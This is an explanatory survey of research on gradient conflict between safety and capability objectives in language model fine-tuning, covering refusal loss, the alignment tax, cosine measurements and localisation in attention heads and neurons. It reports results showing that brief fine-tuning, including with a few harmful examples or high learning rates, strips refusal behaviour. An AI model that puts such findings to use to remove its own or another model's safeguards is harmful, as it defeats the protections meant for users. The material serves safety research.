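# Gradient conflict between safety and capability objectives in language model fine-tuning

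## How fine-tuning sets safety and capability against each other

Gradient conflict occurs when two training objectives push a model's weights in opposing directions. In large language models, the two objectives are often safety, which in practice mostly means refusing harmful requests, and capability at some task, such as arithmetic or programming. The conflict arises during fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. Developers fine-tune models both to specialise them and to make them safer, and each kind of training can undo some of the other. In 2025 and 2026, researchers proposed several methods intended to prevent this by editing the gradients during training.

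### Fine-tuning, refusals and loss

A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text, and those probabilities depend on its weights, which usually number in the billions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the training data are prompts paired with the answers the model should give. Training lowers a loss, a single number that is large when the model gives the desired answers a low probability. For prompts $x$ and answers $y$ from a dataset $D$, the SFT loss is

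$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability of the answer given the prompt. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, and repeats. The number $\eta$ is the learning rate.

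Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns from human comparisons and then scores the language model's outputs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't use a reward model. Its loss falls as the language model shifts probability from the rejected answer in a pair to the preferred one. Developers use both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training to teach models to refuse, for instance by pairing harmful requests with polite refusals.

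Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices per adapted layer, whose product is added to that layer's weights. It usually trains less than 1% of the parameters. The gradient then has entries only for the added matrices, but everything below about gradients still applies.

The usual safety measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Researchers judge the responses using a list of refusal phrases or a second model. The measure is crude because a model can respond safely to a dangerous question without refusing it.

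### Task training that erodes safety

Fine-tuning can make a model more harmful even when the training data is harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. The share of 330 harmful test instructions whose answers received the worst possible harmfulness score rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. More surprisingly, one pass over Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the same rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, even though the Llama run followed the official fine-tuning recipe.

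Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) later reported a larger effect in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They first used 256 extra safety examples to bring Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's attack success rate down to 0%. Fine-tuning all the model's weights on 100 Alpaca examples then raised the rate to 85.7%. With LoRA, the rate rose to 24.5% after 100 examples and 58.8% after 5,000.

Task fine-tuning does not inevitably make a model less safe, although Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) say it does in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, another harmless instruction set. They cut the attack success rate from 16.0% to 4.6% by adjusting ordinary settings such as the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples behind each step), with similar scores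 for instruction following. After fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from a third instruction set, ORCA, no attacks succeeded. These rates come from matching refusal phrases, which is a weak test of whether an attack succeeded, but their direction agrees with Qi and colleagues' earlier finding that higher learning rates and smaller batches did more damage.

Guo and colleagues got the 85.7% figure with a learning rate two and a half times that of the official Llama-2 recipe and batches of 20. Training on their 100 examples also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 14 points. A careful run would not damage general knowledge that much. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, however, the same treatment raised the attack success rate from 0% to 72.4% while lowering the MMLU score by only three points, so general damage can't fully explain the loss of safety.

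Measured changes in safety can depend on the benchmark and on how answers are judged. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, lowered its share of harmful answers from 27.0% to 8.5%. Fine-tuning the same model on multiple-choice science questions raised the share to 48.7%. But models trained on that format often replied to safety questions with a single letter, and the judging model flagged many of those replies as unsafe. Training Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K improved safety on one benchmark and worsened it on another.

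### Safety training that costs capability

The opposite problem goes by the name of the alignment tax, or safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces its study to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as a difference in scores,

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}),$$

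where $\Phi$ is performance on a set of general tests, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ the weights before safety training and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ the weights after it. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) applies the same definition to models that reason at length before answering, and counts no tax when reasoning scores hold steady or rise. Some researchers use the word more broadly: *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes the trouble of implementing a safety technique.

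Guo and colleagues measured their models after the extra safety training and before any task training, which isolates the effect of safety training on capability. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 256 safety examples lowered the attack success rate from 6.2% to 0% and MMLU from 68.6% to 66.5%. Using about 10,000 safety examples also gave a 0% attack success rate, but MMLU fell to 63.1%. The larger set did provide some resistance to later fine-tuning. Training on 100 Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate to 59.6%, compared with 85.7% for the model trained on the smaller set. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the larger set lowered MMLU by about half a point.

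So the capability lost to safety training depends heavily on the model and the amount of training, and it also depends on the training method. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on safety data using SFT followed by DPO, it scored 51.9% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. It scored 64.0% when they altered the safety updates to spare general abilities, so at least that part of the loss was avoidable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reaches a similar conclusion from the wider literature and recommends measuring safety and usefulness jointly instead of assuming that improving one must worsen the other.

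Although the two problems share some mathematics, they need different remedies, because the developer wants to protect safety during task training and everything else during safety training.

### What the inner product predicts

Write $L_T$ for the task loss and $L_S$ for a safety loss, such as the SFT loss on refusals, and call their gradients at the current weights the task gradient $g_T$ and the safety gradient $g_S$. For a small enough change $\Delta$ in the weights, a smooth loss is almost linear, and its first-order Taylor expansion is

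$$L_S(\theta + \Delta) \approx L_S(\theta) + g_S \cdot \Delta.$$

The dot is the inner product: multiply matching entries of the two vectors and add up the results. A step of gradient descent on the task alone is $\Delta = -\eta g_T$. Substituting it shows that the safety loss changes by about

$$-\eta \,(g_S \cdot g_T).$$

Learning the task lowers the safety loss if the inner product is positive and raises it if the inner product is negative. The expression is symmetric, so the same number also predicts how a step on the safety objective alone changes the task loss. This is why it appears in work on both eroded safety and the alignment tax. *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025) approximates the inner product by moving the weights a tiny distance along the safety gradient, measuring how much the loss on useful data changes, and dividing by that distance.

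The inner product grows with the lengths of the vectors, so researchers often divide the lengths out. The result is the cosine similarity,

$$\cos\varphi = \frac{g_T \cdot g_S}{\|g_T\|\,\|g_S\|},$$

which runs from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to 1 for identical ones. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, called two gradients conflicting when this cosine is negative, and later work on language models took over the definition.

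A model with two weights can illustrate gradient conflict. Let the task gradient be (3, 1) and the safety gradient be (−1, 2). Their inner product is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1, which is negative, so the gradients conflict. Their lengths are √10 and √5, so the cosine of the angle between them is −1/√50, or about −0.14. The table gives the first-order change in each loss for three possible steps.

| Step against | Change in task loss | Change in safety loss |
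|---|---|---|
| the task gradient (3, 1) | −10η | +η |
| the safety gradient (−1, 2) | +η | −5η |
| their plain sum (2, 3) | −9η | −4η |

Following either gradient alone slightly harms the other objective. Following their sum lowers both losses, by 9 and 4 times the learning rate. Later methods handle conflicting gradients with a projection or a search for the shortest combination, but neither is needed here.

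### When a conflict does harm

Adding the gradients is the simplest case of fixed weighting, in which the developer chooses the weights of a sum before training and minimises that sum. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, write it as $L_T + \rho L_S$, where the safety weight $\rho$ sets how much the safety loss counts. A step on this objective is $-\eta(g_T + \rho g_S)$, and the safety loss changes by

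$$-\eta\left(g_T \cdot g_S + \rho \|g_S\|^2\right).$$

The second term in the brackets is never negative, so the safety loss rises only when the inner product is negative and its size exceeds $\rho\|g_S\|^2$, the safety weight times the squared length of the safety gradient. In the example, this requires 1 > 5ρ, or a safety weight below 0.2. By the same reasoning, the task loss rises only when ρ is above 10. Any weight between 0.2 and 10 improves both objectives, and the ratio of those limits, 50, equals $1/\cos^2\varphi$. This range is wide when the conflict is mild and narrows as the gradients approach direct opposition.

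Whether a training step harms safety depends on the gradients' relative length and the safety weight as well as the angle between them, so a reported cosine can't settle the question alone. In motivating *SafeGrad*, Yi and colleagues write that when gradients conflict, a step that improves one objective necessarily harms the other, and that a weighted-sum update then degrades safety. The plain sum above is a counterexample to both claims. If the task gradient is made ten times as long, (30, 10), the cosine stays at −0.14, but a step against the plain sum now raises the safety loss by 5η. With equal weights and that cosine, the task gradient has to be about seven times as long as the safety gradient before safety suffers.

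Yu and colleagues wrote that conflicting gradients are "not detrimental on their own" but become so when the gradients also have very unequal lengths and the curvature is high. Curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes along the step. When it is high, the linear estimate overstates the gain on the dominant objective and understates the loss on the other. In multi-task learning more generally, *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted conflicting pairs of gradients throughout training and found that their frequency correlated poorly with model performance.

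A trade-off between safety and capability is unavoidable, however, once the weights are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other weights would lower one loss without raising the other. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' results illustrate this with test scores instead of losses. On GSM8K, ordinary LoRA brought Llama-3.1-8B to 68.5% accuracy with 6.9% harmful answers. SafeLoRA, a variant designed to preserve safety, gave 67.8% and 3.2% at one setting and 49.7% and 2.5% at another. None of these three results is better than another on both measures, so a developer has to choose between accuracy and safety. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, ordinary LoRA reached 72.8% and 8.5% while SafeLoRA reached 79.1% and 6.9%, so ordinary LoRA was not Pareto optimal and there was no reason to accept it.

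Gradients provide only a local version of this test. A point is Pareto-critical if no small step, judged to first order, improves every objective at once. With two non-zero gradients, this happens only when they point in exactly opposite directions. Every Pareto-optimal point of smooth losses is Pareto-critical, but a Pareto-critical point may still be poor, since a much better setting can lie further away. Fixed weighting leads to Pareto-critical points because $g_T = -\rho g_S$ where the weighted sum reaches its minimum, so the gradients have a cosine of −1 unless both are zero. A cosine of −1 at the end of training can therefore simply mean that the optimiser has minimised the weighted sum.

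All of this assumes small steps of plain gradient descent. Many fine-tuning runs use Adam or AdamW, which rescale each entry of the update by its recent size. With the task gradient (3, 1), Adam's first step moves both weights by nearly the same amount, in the direction (−1, −1). The safety loss in the example then falls, although we would expect it to rise based on the inner product of the raw gradients.

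Fine-tuning can also damage safety when the gradients don't conflict. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, analyse a model whose weights already minimise its safety loss. The safety gradient is then zero, so its inner product with any task gradient is also zero, and the harm from a step comes entirely from curvature. Guo and colleagues measured conflict by how closely an example's gradient resembled those of harmful examples. They fine-tuned the Llama model with 256 safety examples on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least resemblance. Its attack success rate rose from 0% to 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for 100 examples chosen at random.

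## Measuring the conflict and locating it in the network

The cosine between a task gradient and a safety gradient depends on which examples researchers use to represent safety, which loss they compute on them, how many examples go into each gradient, when in training they measure it, and which weights they include. Researchers have made these choices differently, which probably explains some of their disagreement about how often the gradients conflict.

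### Choosing a safety gradient

The simplest safety gradient comes from the ordinary SFT loss on harmful prompts paired with refusals. Yi and colleagues take 100 such pairs from a version of BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers labelled for safety. A safety-trained model already refuses most of these prompts, so its refusal loss is low, and the remaining gradient may reflect the wording of the refusal more than the choice to refuse. The cosine between the safety and capability gradients doesn't show how small the safety gradient is, because it ignores magnitude.

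*SafeGrad*, their training method, normally uses a different safety loss: the KL divergence between the original model's predictions on the safety data and those of the model in training. (KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.) At the start of training the two models are identical, so the gradient of this loss is zero and the cosine is undefined. After the weights have moved by a small amount $\delta$, the gradient is roughly $F\delta$, where $F$ is a curvature matrix with no negative eigenvalues. One plain step on the task gives $\delta = -\eta g_T$. If the next batch has about the same task gradient, then

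$$g_T \cdot g_S \approx -\eta\, g_T^\top F g_T \le 0.$$

With this loss, some conflict appears as soon as task training changes the model's predictions on the safety data, even if the new predictions are no less safe. That's fine for a developer who only wants the old behaviour back, but it makes a negative cosine weaker evidence that the task is dangerous.

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASCENT*, replace the refusal loss with a score for the model's own answers. They define

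$$S(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{harm}}}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[s(y)],$$

where $s(y)$ is a safety score from Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that Meta trained to classify unsafe text. Answers consist of discrete tokens, so nobody can differentiate this expression directly. The researchers approximate its gradient by differentiating the judge's score with respect to the weights on the answer's tokens and then applying the chain rule back into the model. This is closer to what safety tests measure, although it also builds the judge's mistakes into the gradient.

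The defence in *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) uses a third version, in which the safety loss is the sum of three terms. The first is an ordinary refusal loss. The second is the same loss computed after switching off the 5% of neurons in each layer that most strongly indicate a harmful prompt. The third is a KL term that keeps the outputs with and without those neurons similar. A model can refuse well and still have a large loss of this kind, so we should expect the gradient of this loss to conflict with the task gradient more often than a plain refusal gradient does.

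Batch size matters too. A gradient from a small batch is the average gradient over the whole dataset plus sampling noise. If the task and safety batches are independent, the noise averages out of the inner product, but it still makes both vectors longer, so the cosine shrinks towards zero:

$$\cos\varphi_{\text{batch}} \approx \frac{\cos\varphi}{\sqrt{(1+n_T)(1+n_S)}}.$$

Here $n_T$ and $n_S$ are the squared length of the noise divided by the squared length of the noise-free gradient, for the task and for safety. If both equal 3, the measured cosine is a quarter of the cosine between the noise-free gradients. Yi and colleagues train with batches of 10, so cosines from single batches in their setting could considerably understate how strongly the two gradients oppose each other.

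A measurement also becomes outdated as training continues. *ASCENT* compares the strongest components of the safety gradient at one step with the same components some steps later. Across four models and four tasks, the average cosine between them stayed above 0.8 for 16 steps in every case, then continued to fall. Yi and colleagues' standard run makes ten passes over 1,000 examples and takes about 1,000 steps, so a single measurement at the start would describe very little of it.

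### Measured cosines on harmless and harmful data

Yi and colleagues measured how the conflict changes as harmful question-and-answer pairs make up more of the fine-tuning data. By default, their experiments use rank-8 LoRA to train Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, on SST2, a dataset of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. The last two columns below are calculated from the measured cosines.

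| Harmful ratio | Measured cosine | Cosine expected from mixing | Task-to-safety length ratio above which a summed step harms safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | none |
| 0.25 | −0.05 | −0.03 | 20 |
| 0.50 | −0.09 | −0.10 | 11.1 |
| 0.75 | −0.13 | −0.15 | 7.7 |
| 1 | −0.16 | −0.16 | 6.3 |

The average gradient on a mixed dataset is the weighted average of the gradients on its parts. The values in the third column are calculated from only the two end values, assuming that the harmless and harmful gradients are perpendicular and equally long, and they come close to the measurements. So there's no sign here that harmful examples make the gradients on harmless ones conflict with safety. The conflict comes from the harmful examples themselves and grows as more are added.

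Even the wholly harmful dataset gives a cosine of only −0.16, which is a little surprising because the harmful and safety examples come from the same source and teach opposite responses to similar prompts. But besides learning to comply, the model learns things like the answer's vocabulary, style and subject matter, and those parts of the gradient needn't oppose refusal.

The cosines poorly predict the amount of damage. Yi and colleagues also report a harmful score, the share of 1,000 harmful test prompts whose answers Llama Guard flags as unsafe. After ordinary fine-tuning, it reached 34.9% at a harmful ratio of 0.05, 51.0% at 0.10 and 53.8% at 0.25. Interpolating between the measured cosines gives about 0.01 at a ratio of 0.05 and −0.01 at 0.10. Most of the damage had therefore already occurred at ratios where the average gradients were almost perpendicular.

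Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned on SST2, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and no harmful examples in the task data, and plotted the cosine at every step. It was negative in a large fraction of them. This is compatible with Yi and colleagues' 0.02, even before considering the different models and safety losses. If the cosine at individual steps averaged 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.05, about a third of the steps would be negative. When cosines cluster around zero, the number of negative steps mostly reflects noise. In Yi and colleagues' data at a harmful ratio of 0.25, by contrast, the cosine stayed negative throughout training.

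Stronger claims about opposition come from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They report three findings about safety-trained models:

1. Safety gradients lie in a low-rank subspace, while utility gradients spread over many more dimensions.
2. The two kinds of gradient are often negatively correlated.
3. A single safety example is enough to estimate the dominant safety direction.

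They use these findings to justify a training method, SPF, that removes the conflicting part of the task gradient.

In *Safety at One Shot*, an overlapping team (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for the first and third findings. They analyzed safety gradients using singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength. Each weight matrix has thousands of possible patterns, but the 20 strongest held 86% of the gradient's squared length in Llama-2-7B-Chat and between 92% and 95% in three other models. They also compared the main directions in the gradient of one general-purpose refusal with those of the average gradient over a whole safety set. The overlap was between 0.75 and 0.94, where 1 means complete overlap.

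Any short text, including a short refusal, will give a low-rank gradient whatever its content. For an ordinary weight matrix, the gradient on one example is a sum of one rank-one matrix per token, so a 30-token example gives a gradient with at most 30 non-zero singular values. Refusals also tend to start with much the same words, which would make their gradients similar. The claim that utility gradients are broader is more informative, but a fair test of it requires task examples as short and repetitive as the refusals.

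*Safety at One Shot* also describes the dominant safety directions as nearly opposite to harmful gradients, which seems inconsistent with the cosine of −0.16. The two results may differ because they compare different amounts of the gradient. Suppose two gradients are exactly opposite within a few directions that hold 16% of each one's squared length, and perpendicular in all other directions. Their cosine over the whole model is then −0.16. Gradients can therefore be nearly opposite in the directions that matter for refusals and still have a cosine close to zero when millions of unrelated weights are included.

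### What a small cosine means

The cosine between two random vectors with $d$ entries has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.001 for a LoRA adapter with a million trained weights. Under this baseline, a cosine of −0.05 is fifty standard deviations from zero, too far to attribute to chance.

Gradients aren't random vectors, though, and if they vary mainly along 100 directions, the standard deviation of the cosine is closer to 0.1, which makes −0.05 unremarkable. A better baseline would be the spread of cosines between the safety gradient and the gradients of many unrelated harmless batches. The cosine between the gradients of two independent safety batches would also help, since it shows how large a cosine the noise allows.

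Springer and colleagues use the random case as a null model. They treat a harmless fine-tuning update as a random unit vector and ask how much of it falls in a small subspace that matters for safety. On average, the share of its squared length in a $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space is $k/d$, or 0.002% for 20 dimensions out of a million. If real updates behaved this way, narrow fine-tuning would almost never damage safety, but they find that real fine-tuning departs from the model systematically. This contradicts the main assumption of the popular argument that unrelated tasks must be safe because everything is perpendicular in high dimensions.

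Whether a small negative cosine does harm also depends on the lengths of the gradients. A summed step raises the safety loss only if the task gradient is more than $\rho/|\cos\varphi|$ times as long as the safety gradient. With a safety weight $\rho$ of 1, this threshold is 6.25 at a cosine of −0.16 and 20 at −0.05. Such ratios may not be extreme when the model already refuses reliably, because the safety gradient is then short.

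The safety weight can be much lower than 1 in practice. SafeInstr, a baseline in Yi and colleagues' experiments, mixes safety examples into the user's data. With 100 safety examples, 1,000 user examples and a loss that weights every example equally, the effective $\rho$ is 0.1, which lowers the threshold at a cosine of −0.05 from 20 to 2. SafeInstr's harmful score rose from 3.1% to 37.5% as the harmful ratio went from 0.05 to 0.25, which Yi and colleagues attribute to conflicting gradients. The low safety weight could be equally responsible, and we can't distinguish the two explanations from a cosine.

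### Why harmless data can still erode safety

Fine-tuning on harmless tasks erodes safety, even when the task is simple classification similar to SST2. In *ASCENT*, ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on AG News, a set of news stories to sort by topic, raised the attack success rate on JailbreakBench from 24.0% to 39.0%. Fine-tuning on GSM8K raised it only to 29.0%. *Safety at One Shot* reports lower rates for the same model on different harmful prompts, but they also rise, from 1.5% before training to 7.6% after training on GSM8K or 30.9% after training on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations to summarise. If the average gradient on harmless data shows no conflict, this damage still needs an explanation.

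The variation between steps can't explain it alone. To first order, the safety loss changes over a whole run by

$$-\eta \sum_t g_S^{(t)} \cdot g_T^{(t)},$$

so steps with a positive inner product offset those with a negative one. Gao and colleagues' frequent conflicts could cancel out almost completely. But the sum contains inner products, and an average cosine gives every step the same weight. A few steps with very long gradients could make the sum negative while the average cosine remained slightly positive. The same applies to individual examples within a harmless dataset, and some screening methods rely on those differences.

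The linear approximation may also be inaccurate. A gradient measured at the starting point doesn't depend on later training settings, so it couldn't have predicted how much safety Kim and colleagues preserved by changing those settings. They preserved more by keeping an exponential moving average of the weights, which smooths the training path. Curvature probably explains much of these differences, since its effect grows with the square of the step length.

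The refusal loss may also measure the wrong thing. JailbreakBench and similar tests measure how a model responds to harmful requests, and some of these tests disguise the requests. The refusal loss measures only the probability the model assigns to one particular refusal of a plainly harmful question. Training could leave that probability unchanged and still make the model more likely to comply with a harmful request in an unfamiliar format. Scoring the model's own answers, as *ASCENT* does, brings the measurement closer to the model's actual behavior for the prompts in the sample.

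Finally, a near-zero cosine for the whole model may conceal strong conflict in some of its parts. The inner product is a sum over components $c$, such as layers or attention heads:

$$g_T \cdot g_S = \sum_c g_T^{(c)} \cdot g_S^{(c)}.$$

Positive terms in one part of the network can cancel negative terms in another. To first order, the change in the safety loss depends only on the total. But if the model's behaviour is more sensitive to larger changes in some parts than in others, the location of the conflict can matter even when the total is zero.

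### Conflict in individual attention heads

*Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to locate the conflict. It studies attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a language model draws on as it processes each new one. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them. The paper deals with safety training, so the developer wants to protect general capabilities. Its method, Conflict-Aware Sparse Tuning (CAST), scores each head before training and then trains only the low-scoring heads.

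The score multiplies two quantities. The first is a rescaled cosine distance, $O(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \cos\varphi_h)$, where $\varphi_h$ is the angle between the safety and utility gradients for the weights of head $h$. It runs from 0 when the gradients point the same way to 1 when they point in opposite directions. The safety gradient comes from 500 harmful prompts and the utility gradient from 500 MMLU questions.

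The second quantity is functional sensitivity. Cai and colleagues switch off one head at a time and record how much the model's accuracy on the MMLU questions changes, and how much its refusal rate on the harmful prompts changes. They convert both changes to percentile ranks among all the heads, $\tilde H_{\text{gen}}$ and $\tilde H_{\text{safe}}$, and compute

$$S(h) = \exp\left(\tilde H_{\text{gen}}(h) - \tilde H_{\text{safe}}(h)\right), \qquad C(h) = O(h)\,S(h).$$

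An attention head gets a high conflict score $C(h)$ if its safety and capability gradients conflict and it matters more for general knowledge than for refusals. Scoring one head with 100 samples takes about a minute on one H800 GPU, so scoring every head in Llama-3.1-8B takes most of a day.

Heads seem to differ in how much their gradients conflict. When Cai and colleagues sort Llama's heads by cosine distance alone, the top quarter averages 0.63 and the bottom quarter 0.33, equivalent to mean cosines of −0.26 and +0.34. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the mean cosines are −0.14 and +0.18. Sorting noisy measurements always produces some spread, so the true differences are probably smaller. The heads with high combined scores cluster in the middle and later layers, roughly 10 to 25.

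To test the score, the researchers split the heads into four equal groups and trained one group at a time on 10,000 safety examples, half harmful and half harmless. They trained only the query matrices, one of several sets of weights in each head, and averaged the results over three random seeds. Each pair in the table gives general capability, then safety. Capability is the average accuracy on two multiple-choice tests and two maths tests, and safety is the average share of harmful prompts that the model resisted.

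| Heads trained | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
| Highest-scoring quarter | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |
| Lowest-scoring quarter | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |
| All, with PCGrad | 59.7 / 89.8 | 74.1 / 77.0 | 38.6 / 58.9 |
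| Lowest-scoring quarter, with PCGrad | 64.8 / 89.7 | 74.2 / 80.4 | 36.5 / 65.4 |

Training the lowest-scoring quarter preserved more capability than training the highest-scoring quarter on all three models. It was also slightly safer on Llama and Qwen. On Mistral, capability was 13 points higher but safety was 5 points lower, so the claim of equivalent safety doesn't hold for that model.

Most of the benefit over full training comes from training fewer heads, and only a small part from knowing which ones to train. In the random control, training a random quarter of the heads recovered 21 points of capability on both Llama and Qwen compared with training every head. Choosing the lowest-scoring heads instead added 3.5 points on Llama, 2.8 on Qwen and 1.7 on Mistral. The random heads also gave slightly better safety on Llama and Mistral.

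Cai and colleagues conclude that most of the capability loss comes from a small group of high-conflict heads, but their results for the four groups support this on only one model, Mistral. Training each group, from the highest-scoring to the lowest, reduced Mistral's capability by 16.2, 7.7, 4.3 and 2.9 points, so the top group accounts for about half of the total. On Llama the losses declined more gradually, from 10.1 to 8.8, 7.4 and 4.8. On Qwen they were 22.1, 23.9, 23.0 and 3.6. Three quarters of Qwen's heads were therefore about equally harmful to train, yet training a random quarter, which should contain mostly those heads, lowered capability by only 6.4 points.

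The Qwen figures depend heavily on GSM8K. Training the highest-scoring heads cut accuracy there from 91.0% to 36.2%, while MMLU fell by only three points. Examples from the models trained on all heads suggest a reason, as these models often gave just a number instead of working through the problem, and one refused to calculate a babysitter's pay. Some of the measured capability loss is therefore a change in how the model responds, learned from the safety data, and this change may appear or disappear abruptly between runs.

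#### Head selection compared with gradient projection

Yu and colleagues introduced the projection method PCGrad in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*. When two gradients conflict, PCGrad removes from each the part that opposes the other. Cai and colleagues applied it to all heads as a baseline, computing the utility gradient from the 500 MMLU questions. For Llama, selecting heads without projection did better than PCGrad on both safety and capability. For Qwen and Mistral, PCGrad preserved more capability, but head selection produced safer models. The comparison is imperfect because PCGrad uses gradients from MMLU questions throughout training and MMLU is also one of the capability tests.

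When the two methods were combined, PCGrad's projection reduced the gap in capability between training the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring heads from 13.3 points to 1.6 on Mistral and from 5.3 to 2.8 on Llama, but the gap stayed at 18.5 on Qwen. If opposing gradients were the only reason some heads are risky to train, projection should have closed the gap on all three models. Since it made no difference on Qwen, something other than first-order conflict must be responsible there.

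#### How well the score predicts the cost

Cai and colleagues also check whether the conflict score predicts how much capability a model loses in safety training per point of safety gained. The Pearson correlation between a group's average score and this ratio was 0.95 for Llama, 0.73 for Qwen and 0.95 for Mistral, but each correlation is based on only four points. If the two variables were unrelated and normally distributed, every correlation between −1 and 1 would be equally likely with four points, so chance would produce one at least as far from zero as 0.73 about 27% of the time, and one at least as far as 0.95 about 5% of the time. Together, the three results are some evidence of a real relationship, but they don't show that the score can predict the loss precisely.

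It is also unclear whether both parts of the score are necessary. On Llama, the overall drop in performance had a correlation of 0.96 with cosine distance alone and 0.99 with sensitivity alone, both at least as high as its correlation with the combined score. The combined score did better on Qwen and Mistral. It was also more reliable at predicting drops in MMLU performance, for which cosine distance alone had a correlation of −0.13 on Llama.

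The conflict map changes with the calibration data, which is the biggest problem for the idea that it is fixed. When Cai and colleagues calculated the scores from 100 GSM8K problems instead of MMLU questions, the lowest-scoring quarter of heads became the worst group to train on Llama, with a capability of 54.7 compared with 62.1 for the next group up. They suggest that switching off one head rarely breaks a chain of reasoning, because other heads can compensate, so the test underestimates the heads that matter for maths. Qwen's map was unstable even when the calibration questions still came from MMLU. With 100 questions instead of 500, capability was 73.9 after training the highest-scoring quarter and 74.7 after training the lowest-scoring quarter, a gap of 0.8 points compared with the original 18.5.

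CAST also maps only the query matrices, and does so only once, before training. Most of a transformer's weights are in its feed-forward layers, where conflicts could be larger or differently distributed. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that the relevant components can change during training. Their defence updates its list of safety-critical neurons every 200 steps. When they used a fixed list, an attack that removes such neurons succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 4% when the list was updated. However, their training deliberately spreads safety to new neurons, so a map might stay accurate for longer in an ordinary run.

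### Neurons that serve both helpfulness and harmlessness

Evidence from individual neurons suggests that conflict arises in particular places because the two objectives use some of the same components. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) studied the models that score answers in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They trained 54 reward models from the SmolLM2 and GPT-2 families, some only on comparisons about helpfulness, some only on comparisons about harmlessness, and some on both.

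The mixed models often did worse than the specialised ones. On average, they correctly answered 57% of the helpfulness test items that at least one specialised model got right, and 62% of the equivalent harmlessness items. The mixed models kept simple behaviours, such as preferring a refusal to an offensive answer, much better than they kept the ability to spot an answer that only looks helpful.

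Tanwar and Atanasova identified the neurons for each objective by ranking neurons by their average activation on that objective's data and taking the top 10%. Switching off the harmlessness neurons in the harmlessness-only models lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points on average and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the helpfulness neurons in the helpfulness-only models lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks. Each set of neurons therefore improves performance on its own objective and tends to reduce it on the other.

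The two sets shared nearly half of their neurons, compared with about 10% expected from random selection. Some neurons are highly active on almost any text and would appear in both sets, so the overlap alone doesn't show competition. The patching experiment is better evidence. The researchers copied the activations of the shared neurons, which made up less than 5% of the network, from a specialised model into the mixed model. Activations from the helpfulness model and the harmlessness model pushed the mixed model's scores in opposite directions, which shows that the same neurons carried incompatible signals.

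We would expect this if the two objectives were pulling the same weights in different directions. But Tanwar and Atanasova measured activations, not gradients, and their reward models were much smaller than the language models in the other experiments. Linking the two kinds of evidence would require computing the helpfulness and harmlessness gradients for the weights feeding the shared neurons and checking whether they conflict more there than in the rest of the network.

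## Combining helpfulness and harmlessness gradients in preference training

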